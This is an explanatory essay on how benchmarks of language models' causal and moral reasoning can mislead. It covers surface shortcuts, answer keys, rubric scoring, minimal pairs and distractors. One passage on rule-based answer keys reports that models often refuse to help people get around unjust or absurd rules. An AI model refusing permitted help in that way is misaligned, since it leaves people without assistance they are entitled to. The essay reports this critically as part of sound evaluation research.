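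Clarke and colleagues also found that removing a single token can sharply change GPT-5.2's accuracy. They took questions about the overall probability of an outcome, removed one token at a time, and ran each version 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100% to about 0%. In a nearly identical question, baseline accuracy was 8%, and removing any of several unimportant tokens raised it to nearly 100%. These questions require arithmetic, and GPT-5.2 answered 75% of them correctly without reasoning and 99% with it, so the instability may come from attempting the arithmetic in one step.

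A program that clearly does no causal reasoning can score 87% on CLadder, so CLadder scores can't establish that a model reasons about causes. How the language models reach their answers is still unknown.

### Near-chance scores on CounterBench

Models that have learned to reason about causes should also do well on a similar test from another source. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invented things such as Ziklo and Blaf. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

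These results are strange because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% on CounterBench, which has questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, but answered 93.4% of the CLadder questions of that type correctly with reasoning. Much older models have done far better on CounterBench when the prompt explained the task. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% when told to work through the causal graph in steps, and 89.4% with a longer procedure that included worked examples. Clarke and colleagues, by contrast, asked for a one-word answer.

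The format may account for much of the failure. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. GPT-4o mini did this in four of the five categories in Chen and colleagues' tests. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that guesses at random.

The answer key also relies on conventions that a reader has to learn. In one item, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and a causal chain leads from Plog to Wrox. According to the key, Wrox would occur without Nuv, because Druk would then be absent and Plog would occur. This answer requires reading "Nuv causes Druk" to mean that Druk never happens without Nuv. The key is defensible because the question rules out unmentioned causes. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample, but only after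 practice examples, written guidelines and a discussion of the standards.

However, one example in Chen and colleagues' prompt contradicts itself. Pexu causes Kraz, and Hwax requires Pexu to occur without Kraz, so Hwax can never occur. Yet the text says that someone observed it.

The random forest did no better than chance on CLadder's fixed-rule questions, so its success on CounterBench, which consists entirely of such questions, also needs explaining. Clarke and colleagues call this transfer, but they don't make clear whether they trained the forest on CLadder or on part of CounterBench. In either case, CounterBench must have surface patterns of its own. If the first cause in a simple chain is removed, the outcome doesn't happen, so a "yes" usually requires a "not" or an "or" in the rules, and the forest's features include both words.

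The near-chance scores show that success on CLadder doesn't necessarily carry over to a similar test with a terse prompt. To show that the models can't do the reasoning, a test would have to explain the conventions first, and the models would still have to fail.

### Familiar words and the order of telling

Shortcuts can come from ordinary language as well as from patterns in a generator. A model may answer that smoking increases the risk of cancer because those words often occur together, regardless of the numbers in the question. Yu and Zhou tried to separate such associations from causal structure by replacing the variable names in CLadder questions with symbols, so that "smoking" becomes X₁ and "cancer" becomes X₂. The probabilities and the right answer stay the same.

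On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and that of nine larger models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. The drop was largest for topics on which people have strong expectations, such as vaccines.

One changed answer suggests how two shortcuts can interact. Of the patients not assigned a drug, 71% had low cholesterol and 48% had a sister. Of those assigned it, 76% had low cholesterol and 8% had a sister. Does having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? The story is absurd, but suppose that assignment is random and affects cholesterol only by way of having a sister. The effect is then the change in cholesterol divided by the change in sisters:

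(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

The correct answer is no, although comparing the first two numbers suggests yes. Qwen2.5-14B answered no with 99% confidence, but switched to yes with 55% confidence when the names were replaced. Its first answer may have been right only because sisters have nothing to do with cholesterol.

Damaged questions probably caused part of the overall drop. In another of the three examples that Yu and Zhou print, freckles are X₃ in the facts, but the question is about X₂, which stands for a different word. In the coffee example, the facts still mention people who "drink coffee", while the question is about "X₂ coffee". Yu and Zhou point out that replacing names made no difference in CLadder questions that already used invented words. But the models were near chance on those questions, or gave almost the same answer every time, so their accuracy could not fall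 much.

Yu and Zhou found larger drops on two commonsense tests, CRASS and e-CARE. On CRASS, the nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0%. But on these tests they replaced every noun. If someone carries a glowing X₁ into an X₂ and closes the X₃, for example, nobody can work out why the X₄ woke with X₅. Readers need the nouns' meanings to tell which causes are at work, so this result doesn't separate word associations from causal knowledge.

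Current reasoning models seem to depend less on familiar names, at least on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on published questions with unfamiliar or invented variables and 94.7% on their new questions with everyday variables.

A model can also use the order in which a story mentions events as a shortcut, since writers often mention causes before effects. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models write short stories from chains of up to 20 events. Some stories told the chain forwards and others told it backwards, for example starting with a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o did very well when asked about causes in the forward stories and much worse on the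 backward ones, where it often took the earlier-mentioned event for the cause. Errors increased with story length.

Yamin and colleagues also tested stories that contradict what a model would predict, such as one in which a stressful job leads to lack of sleep and then to happiness. The next table shows accuracy on stories built from real sentences on the web, each with a chain of three to nine events.

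| How the answer was obtained | Story fits expectations | Story contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Direct question, with step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Model writes out the causal graph, and a program reads off the answer | 97.9% | 93.2% |

The model could extract the right causes from the story but often didn't use them when asked directly. In the backward stories, its own graph no longer gave it an advantage when it was also given the story. Three graduate students recovered the right chain in over 98% of a sample of the invented stories, so those stories were clear. But the students weren't asked whether a distant event in the chain "causes" another, and people might hesitate over some of those questions too. The models are also old by now, since GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B all came out in 2024.

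### Five controls

Before using a set of questions, a tester should train a simple baseline on it. Brown and colleagues divide the questions into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every question has a score from a baseline that wasn't trained on it. The features should include comparisons between numbers and combinations of words, because word counts missed patterns in CLadder. The tester then reports the baseline's score beside the model's, and rewrites or removes questions that are easy for the baseline.

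Removing questions can make a benchmark harder to answer from surface patterns. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with rules aimed at its patterns. Their trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap between the two scores widened. Removing the same number of questions at random didn't widen it. However, the new version has a different mix of question types, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

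The tester should also hide part of the input. For the tent, this could mean asking whether the campers will wake up ill without telling the story, or telling it without naming the device. If a model does better than someone who always gives the most common answer, it is using something in the remaining text. To find out what, the tester can compare a model's score on the partial questions before and after training on other questions from the set. On VSI-Bench, such training added 17.9 points for a model that saw only the text, which suggests that it learned patterns in the test. On MMMU, a knowledge test with pictures, training added almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. The model relied mostly on what it already knew, so rearranging the answers wouldn't fix the problem.

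A tester can check whether a model uses a necessary fact by deleting it from the question and offering "there isn't enough information" as an answer. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", a model that notices the gap still has to guess. The tester should estimate how well a sensible guesser would do, ideally by giving the same edited questions to people. The tester can also delete an irrelevant sentence of similar length from other copies of the original questions. If accuracy falls just as much, the model is reacting to the editing rather than to the missing fact.

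A good test of transfer is one that other people built around the same relation, with its conventions explained to the model. It helps to try at least two prompts, report how often the model answers "yes", and run the simple baseline on the second test too. A test with free answers avoids yes-or-no patterns, but its scores may measure something else. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asks open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 64.62%. A judge model gave those scores based on how well each answer was argued, so the difference between them and an accuracy on CLadder can't be read as a failure to transfer.

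Finally, testers should keep the generator and nearly all its questions private. Clarke and colleagues recommend this because a model can learn the generator's patterns from published examples even if it never sees the test questions. A few handwritten examples are enough to show readers what the test is like. Even private questions can leak once testers use them, so testers should write new templates for each round and train the simple baseline on the old questions to see whether it can answer the new ones.

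## Questions about what one should do

The program that generates a CLadder question also computes its answer. The tester needs another answer key for a question like what Ana should do when her friends carry a glowing grill into their tent, because no program can compute that answer. A normative answer also has several parts, and a model can get any of them wrong.

### The parts of a normative answer

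Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities. In the tent they look like this:

1. Noticing the facts that matter. The coals still glow, the campers will shut the door, and they are about to sleep.
2. Turning those facts into reasons. The coals will poison the sleepers, and that is a reason to stop them. This step joins a causal belief to a norm.
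3. Weighing reasons that conflict. The friends are cold and may resent being told what to do, but neither counts for much against their lives.
4. Reaching a verdict that fits the weighing. Ana should stop them.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds the ability to recognise when one needs more information. If the story didn't say whether the coals were still hot, a good answer would be that Ana should check.

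The tester can ask about each part in a separate conversation:

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Which facts in this story bear on what Ana should do? |
| Causal premise | What will happen to the air in the tent overnight? |
| Norm | Ana's friends are about to do something that will poison them, and only she knows it. What should she do? |
| Weighing | The grill will poison Ana's friends, but they are cold and will be angry if she takes it away. What should she do? |
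| Verdict | What should Ana do? |

The questions about the norm and the weighing state the danger, so a model can answer them without having learned anything about charcoal. If a model answers that Ana should help carry the grill, its answers to the separate questions show whether it lacks the causal belief or the norm. A model that answers every separate question correctly and still gets the verdict wrong has failed to combine those answers.

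To find out where the model failed, the tester can add one sentence to the original story, such as "The coals will fill the tent with a poisonous gas." If this corrects the verdict, the model probably hadn't used its causal belief. But the sentence also hints that gas matters, so the tester should add a sentence about something irrelevant to another copy of the story.

Missing causal beliefs do lead to bad moral answers in practice. In *MoReBench*'s chess academy case, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify that relying on an AI tutor could stunt the students' own thinking and so hurt their results in the coming tournament. GPT-5 mini did. A tester who looked only at the recommendation might have blamed Gemini's values instead of the missing causal belief.

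Noticing a relevant fact doesn't always lead a model to a good decision. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) kept a dilemma and a person's demographic group the same and changed only how the story conveyed the group. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when models had to infer the group instead of reading a label. The rise persisted when they inferred the group correctly, so they were responding differently to the same fact. Perhaps models learned in training to be more cautious when they see a label.

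### What most tests have measured

Few tests break a normative answer into parts in this way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated language models' moral abilities.

| What the evaluation did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked for a verdict | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for reasons | 33 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasons | 27 |
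| Tested whether models pick out and weigh relevant facts | 23 |
| Checked whether verdicts were within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Tested whether models knew they needed more information | 3 |

Some of the 23 papers that tested whether models recognize relevant facts did so only indirectly, by changing a story and checking whether the verdict changed. Almost every paper also used short stories in which the relevant details had already been separated from the irrelevant ones. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model", and found only one paper that made models extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information.

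The tent story has the same weakness. It mentions glowing coals and a closed zip because they matter, and any reader who knows how stories work will suspect this. Kilov and colleagues list other ways writers reveal the answer, including loaded verbs such as "steal" and a closing question that makes it clear there is a dilemma. A model could learn to use these as shortcuts. On a real campsite, Ana would have to pick out the grill herself from among boots, cups, a torch and a dog.

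### Four kinds of answer key

In the original tent story, Ana should step in according to nearly any sensible answer key. The choice of key matters more if the campers are strangers who have already told her to mind her own business.

The commonest choice is majority opinion. It has a good case when the question is about a shared norm, because what most people accept is itself evidence of what the norm is. It is also cheap, and it shows the tester how divided people are. But Snoswell and colleagues point out that combining many people's judgments can produce a set that contradicts itself, even if every person is consistent. Suppose three people answer three questions about the strangers:

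| | Are the coals dangerous? | Should one step in when strangers are in danger? | Should Ana step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that agreed with the majority about the danger and the norm, and then reasoned correctly, would be marked wrong on the verdict. Majorities can also be mistaken. Kilov and colleagues compare a model that predicts popular verdicts to one that predicts how people answer mathematics questions, including the common mistake of thinking that division always makes numbers smaller.

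Experts should make fewer such mistakes. They know the relevant facts, have met the usual objections and can explain their answers, which matters most in fields like medicine. But experts also disagree, so the answer key can depend on which experts are chosen. *MoReBench* relied on 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy, of whom more than half lived in the United States and nearly three-quarters were men. A second expert reviewed every rubric to reduce the influence of any one person's views, but two philosophers may share a view that others reject.

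A written rulebook removes this dependence on who is answering. Anyone can check a verdict against the rules, and where a rule is legitimate, following it is often what one should do. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) takes this approach with Chinese regulations on assisted reproduction. But a rule can be unjust, badly written or not cover the case. "No fires after ten" would forbid using the grill in the tent at eleven but allow it at nine. An answer key based on rules would also mark a model correct for refusing to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on the survey, reports that models often refuse in such cases, and in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* he blames their training.

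Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether an answer is reasonable. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people in a free society can disagree about moral questions. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. In the case of the strangers, a grader using this standard could accept both "warn them again and fetch the warden" and "take the grill out anyway", but reject "help them carry it in".

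This approach avoids penalising a model for taking one side of a real disagreement. Its main fault is that it can accept too many views. Lazar acknowledges that it counts some rather unpleasant ones as reasonable, such as a morality built on selfish non-interference. Someone who held that view might say Ana should go back to her own tent. To exclude this answer, the tester has to decide where the range of reasonable views ends, and people will disagree about that too.

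A tester can fairly mark the model's verdict when all four keys agree. When they disagree, the tester learns more from whether the model noticed the gas and the strangers' objection, and gave each some weight, than from its verdict.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that even undisputed verdicts are not enough to show that a model is morally competent. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university.

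*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from its use in particular situations. With people, we often explain good performance by competence. That explanation is less secure for a language model because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) restates their point that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models haven't seen, written so that the familiar response is wrong.

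Haas and colleagues also stress that moral questions have many dimensions. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary many such details, some relevant and some not, and check which ones change the answer. It would also vary the question's format. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply.

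The remaining difficulty is that norms vary across cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest it may take a global effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a more modest proposal to measure competence by structural conditions before deciding which values a model should have. A tester could then find that a model's judgments are disorganised without deciding whose norms are right.

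May does not believe current systems have moral competence, whereas Lazar thinks they are close to it when reasoning about single cases in text. The two authors are partly answering different questions. Lazar counts a model as competent about a case if its answer is acceptable and well argued. May also wants to know what the answer is based on, because a model that only imitated moral competence would argue fluently too.

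### A father who donates sperm to his son

Haas and colleagues illustrate the facsimile problem with the case of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would raise the child as its father but would genetically be its half-brother. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports that an objection on grounds of incest would suggest that the model is matching patterns, since most texts that mention a father, his son's partner and a pregnancy together would be about something very wrong.

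The usual objections to incest mostly don't apply. Nobody has sex with a relative. The child's genetic parents are the older man and his son's partner, who aren't blood relatives, so the child isn't at raised risk of inheriting two copies of the same harmful gene.

A nearby case shows what difference this makes. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* describes an infertile couple who want sperm from the wife's brother, and treats the kinship objection as sound. The genetic parents would then be siblings. Suppose one of their own parents carries a single copy of a gene that causes disease only in people with two copies. Each sibling inherits it with probability ½ and passes it on with probability ½, so the child gets two copies with probability

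½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16.

That is a strong reason against using the brother's sperm, but it doesn't apply to the father's. A model that objects to both donations in the same words is probably responding to the fact that the donor is a relative.

But a sound objection to the father's donation could look much like pattern matching. "This would confuse the family's relationships" might be a taboo repeated out of place, or a real worry about a child whose grandfather is its genetic father. The son might also feel unable to refuse his father, and the family might plan to hide the truth from the child. A thoughtful person could advise against the donation for these reasons, so marking every objection as pattern matching would treat one side of a reasonable disagreement as a mistake.

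The tester can ask which fact the objection depends on and then change that fact. If the objection is about pressure, it should weaken when the son proposed the idea himself and a counsellor has spoken to everyone separately. If it is about secrecy, it should weaken when the parents plan to tell the child. An objection based on inherited disease is wrong here. Stanford's course page *Moral evaluations* contrasts a version involving concealed intercourse with one involving a licensed clinic and everyone's consent. If a model condemns both equally, its judgment does not take into account the facts that distinguish them.

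A model can also approve of the brother's donation without moral understanding. It may be applying a stored rule that anything consenting adults arrange through a clinic is acceptable. Newer models may also have been trained on the expected answer, since *Nature* published the case.

### Clean cases and noisy ones

Kilov and colleagues tested the parts of a moral answer separately in two experiments. In the first, six models and members of the public answered five questions about each of twelve published stories. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and said which was better on each part.

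The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. Each system gets a score β, and the probability that people prefer system A's answer to system B's is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The public's answers have a score of 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for noticing relevant facts, which means people would prefer its answer to the public's about 58% of the time.

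The second experiment used twelve new stories with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words taken out. Professional philosophers also answered, and 586 people judged. The table counts the models that did significantly better or worse than the public.

| Part of the answer | Published stories | New, noisy stories |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing relevant facts | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
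| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
| Identifying missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

With the published stories, no model was significantly worse than the public on any part. With the noisy stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for noticing, −0.35, which means people would choose its answer over the public's only about 41% of the time. Models that did worse had trouble mainly at the start, when picking out facts. Once they had picked some out, they were about as good as people at attaching reasons to them.

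Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate models because the relevant details are already picked out for them. This is plausible, but the noisy stories were also new, while models may have seen the published ones in training. The drop in performance could come from the noise, the unfamiliar stories or both. Adding noise to only half of the new stories would have separated these explanations.

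The human comparison also needs care, because the answers attributed to "the public" are better than a typical person's. For each story, the researchers chose the best of several human answers but took each model's first. The philosophers did no better than the public on any part, but the judges were also members of the public and may not reward what philosophers are good at. The result therefore may not show that answer keys written by experts have little advantage.

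A larger test from the same research group has since found no such weakness. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asks models to list the morally relevant features of a story. One story is about a woman who wants to skip a family ritual and pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives. Lazar reports that across 1,000 cases, models listed much the same features whether or not the researchers added irrelevant material around the story. Only a very small model was strongly affected by the added material.

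Newer models are probably better at this than those of early 2025. But the larger test compares each model's list with its own earlier list, so a model that overlooks the same important fact both times will still look consistent. The instruction to list moral features also implies that there are some to find, a hint Ana doesn't get when she sees her friends pick up the grill.

### Low marks on MoReBench

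*MoReBench* is designed to grade reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. Its 1,000 scenarios come with 23,018 rubric points, about 23 each. Experts gave each point a weight from −3 (very damaging) to +3 (essential). A judge model decides whether a model's text meets each point. An answer earns a positive point's weight by including it and a negative point's weight by avoiding it, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns.

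A weighted rubric for Ana might look like this:

- recognises that the coals give off a dangerous gas (+3);
- has Ana act before anyone falls asleep (+3);
- suggests another way to keep warm (+1);
- advises her to leave the others alone because it's their tent (−3).

An answer that explains the gas and suggests extra blankets, but omits when Ana should act, scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 out of 10, or 70%.

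*MoReBench*'s main results cover the reasoning that models write before their final answers. The 14 models averaged 81.1% on avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% on identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9% on explaining how the considerations fit together. The researchers saw this as evidence that skill at mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to moral reasoning.

Those figures depend heavily on which text one marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9% for fitting considerations together in its reasoning, the lowest of all the models. Some companies, including Google, don't release their models' full reasoning, so *MoReBench* had to use summaries, which may leave out points the model considered. When Zhu and Lazar looked at final answers instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 13 models they compared, at 75.1%. The lowest score was 63.4%.

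It is hard to say whether 63% or 75% is a poor score. Zhu and Lazar object that no philosophers did the same task for comparison. *MoReBench* does contain something close to that comparison. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one conclusion, experts wrote good analyses of about 500 words for 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics passed. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, as the description of the scoring implies, the experts scored lower than the models. The printed formula can also run from −1 to 1, which would put the experts at about 77%, slightly above the best model. On either reading, the models don't look far worse than people.

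### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar then gave models the philosophers' task. For 100 of the cases, each model wrote a rubric of at least 20 points, and the judge model from *MoReBench* checked whether the rubric included each of the philosophers' points.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's rubric | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
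| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. *MoReBench* had told its experts to write points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the 11,450 points in the public half of the test as breaking this instruction and rewrote them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. One original point required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires only the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. With the rewritten points, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

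Zhu and Lazar are right that an answer shouldn't lose marks for omitting something a good answer could omit, so the original scores don't show that models reason badly. But the rewriting also made the test so easy that it can no longer be used to distinguish strong reasoners from weak ones. On the changed points, the average score rose from 58.5% to 96.3% for three strong models and from 54.1% to 94.4% for two small ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

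### Knowledge, reasoning or a lenient measure

The small models' rubrics raise the same doubt. LLaMA 3.1 8B's rubrics covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower.

One explanation is that writing a rubric mainly tests knowledge. To list "the danger of fumes", "the friends' right to decide" and "the cold", a model has to notice facts and turn them into reasons, but it doesn't have to weigh those reasons or reach a verdict. Zhu and Lazar accept much of this. They say that rubrics show what a model knows, while an ordinary answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge, and that their method can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons. If this explanation is right, small and large models know similar things about everyday moral problems but the large ones are better at using what they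 know, which would explain the gap between their ordinary answers.

The measure may also be lenient. The judge model decided whether a philosopher's point expressed "the same underlying evaluative point" as something in the model's list. A broad item, such as "considers the consequences for everyone affected", might be counted as matching several specific points. Zhu and Lazar also compared rubrics with a cruder measure of how similar two points are in wording and topic. It found matches for only 53.5% of the philosophers' ideas across all 500 public cases. That method misses ideas in unfamiliar wording, so 53.5% is probably too low, but the gap between it and 89% shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

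GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 points per case, but long lists don't explain the high coverage by themselves, because Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6% with about 23 points per case, the same as the philosophers. General points are a more serious concern. About 37% of *MoReBench*'s points are about the clarity and logic of the reasoning, and the instructions for writing a rubric name these categories. A model could cover many of those points with items that would suit any dilemma, such as "connects the considerations to the conclusion".

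To measure how much of a score comes from generic points, a tester could check the rubric a model wrote for one case against the philosophers' points for an unrelated case. If a rubric about a chess academy covers 40% of the points about a retracted scientific paper, only the part of a score above 40% is evidence that the model responded to the details of the case. Zhu and Lazar report no such comparison.

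Until someone runs it, the evidence supports only the claim that even small models can name most of the considerations a philosopher would raise about a tidy written dilemma when asked for a list. Naming the fumes is only part of answering the question about Ana. The model must also give them the right weight, and to show that it does, a tester would have to check whether its verdict depends on them.

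## Pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact

A tester can check whether a model's verdict depends on the fumes by removing them from the story and asking again. The usual tool is a minimal pair, two scenarios that differ in a single fact. In one version of the tent story, the grill is full of glowing coals when the campers carry it inside. In the other, they empty it first.

Some changes should alter the answer and others shouldn't:

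| Change to the tent story | Will the campers wake with headaches? | Should Ana tell them to take the grill out? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| They empty out the coals first | No | No |
| They burn wood instead of charcoal | Yes | Yes |
| The tent is green instead of blue | Yes | Yes |
| Ana reads about that night in a newspaper a week later | Yes | No |

A model must change its answers when the grill is empty, which tests sensitivity, and keep them when the grill burns wood or the tent is a different colour, which tests invariance. In the newspaper version, the campers still fall ill, but Ana can no longer help them. A model that has only learned to associate "grill in a tent" with "stop them" will get the question about headaches right and the one about Ana wrong.

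Changing a fact has an advantage over deleting it, since both versions still have a definite answer.

### Marking both stories together

Suppose a tester writes many pairs like the full grill and the empty one, and asks about each story whether it would be wrong for Ana to say nothing. A model that always answers "wrong" gets one story in every pair right, so it scores 50% if the tester marks each story separately and 0% if both answers in a pair must be right. Guessing also scores lower when pairs are marked as a whole, as with the grouped yes-or-no questions in ETHICS.

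| Way of answering | Stories right | Both right, when the answers should differ | Same answer twice, when the answers should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wrong" | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third column measures sensitivity and the fourth measures invariance. Counting how often the answer changes isn't enough to measure sensitivity, because a model that got every pair backwards would score 100%. The tester also has to report both measures, as the first row shows.

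A model's accuracy on single stories doesn't determine how often it gets both stories in a pair right. If it gets 80% of the dangerous stories and 80% of the harmless ones right, it can get both right in anywhere from 60% of pairs, if its mistakes all fall in different pairs, to 80%, if they fall in the same pairs.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. If a model advises Ana to speak up in 80% of runs, two runs of the same story will give different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Before attributing a changed answer to the colour of the tent, the tester should run each version several times and measure how often answers to the same version differ.

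### When an edit changes more than the fact

If the tester creates the dangerous version of each story by adding a sentence about the glowing coals, that version will be longer, and a model can get every pair right by answering "wrong" to the longer story. Similarly, if the dangerous stories mention choking and darkness while the harmless ones are cheerful, a model can respond to the tone and ignore the coals.

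The tester can add a harmless sentence of the same length to the other story, and write some pairs in which the dangerous story sounds cheerful and the safe one sounds ominous. For example, the campers laugh as they carry in the glowing grill in one story, and in the other they drag an empty grill through the dark while something howls. Results on such pairs show whether the model's answers depend on the coals or the mood.

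Even the labels on the options can change a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran a test in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model decides who dies. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the apparent preferences of LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. They also found that the program behind the original test had spread attributes such as age unevenly between the two labels, so a model that tended to choose one label could appear to prefer saving the old or the young.

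People can also disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant, as with the strangers who tell Ana to mind her own business. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes small edits to dilemmas without changing their physical consequences. Some edits describe the suffering more vividly. Others change how the people are related, which matters on some moral views but not on a strictly impartial one.

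### Dilemmas built from causal diagrams

Writing good pairs by hand is slow. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in templates based on causal diagrams. They varied three things that earlier research had linked to moral judgment:

- whether the harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect of it;
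- whether it is avoidable or would happen anyway;
- whether the person causes it by acting or fails to prevent it.

This gives eight versions of each scenario, so the 50 scenarios make 400 stories. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will close it for a while and disappoint the residents. In the avoidable version, the park stays open if Noor does nothing, while in the unavoidable one the city would close it for construction anyway. In the versions where Noor's part is an omission, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't intervene.

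A hundred people rated stories from ten of the scenarios. They found harm less permissible when it was avoidable (an estimated difference of 0.24) and when it was a means to an end (0.09). GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern. Fränken and colleagues had also expected people to judge acts more harshly than omissions, but they report no clear effect, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

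The small effects may be partly due to the stories. Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers may have assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make avoidable and unavoidable harm harder to tell apart. The omission stories also add a second person, so they differ from the others in more than one fact. GPT-4 had trouble keeping means and side effects distinct when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had to have it write them separately. If the stories don't contain the intended difference, even a careful reader will appear insensitive to it.

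These are also averages, which can move in the right direction even if a model gets many individual pairs wrong. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models, so these results are for systems from 2023.

### Foul smells and moral verdicts

In some psychology experiments, trivial details of the surroundings affected how people treated each other. Shoppers, for example, were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether language models show a similar effect. They used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant short passages, which they placed before moral questions. A passage might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and none was meant to give a reason for answering differently.

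The unpleasant passages had large effects on small models. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) would choose the right action by about 30 percentage points. When Gemma 3 (4 billion) judged other people's everyday behaviour, the passages raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 points. The answers of GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, changed less. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some worse.

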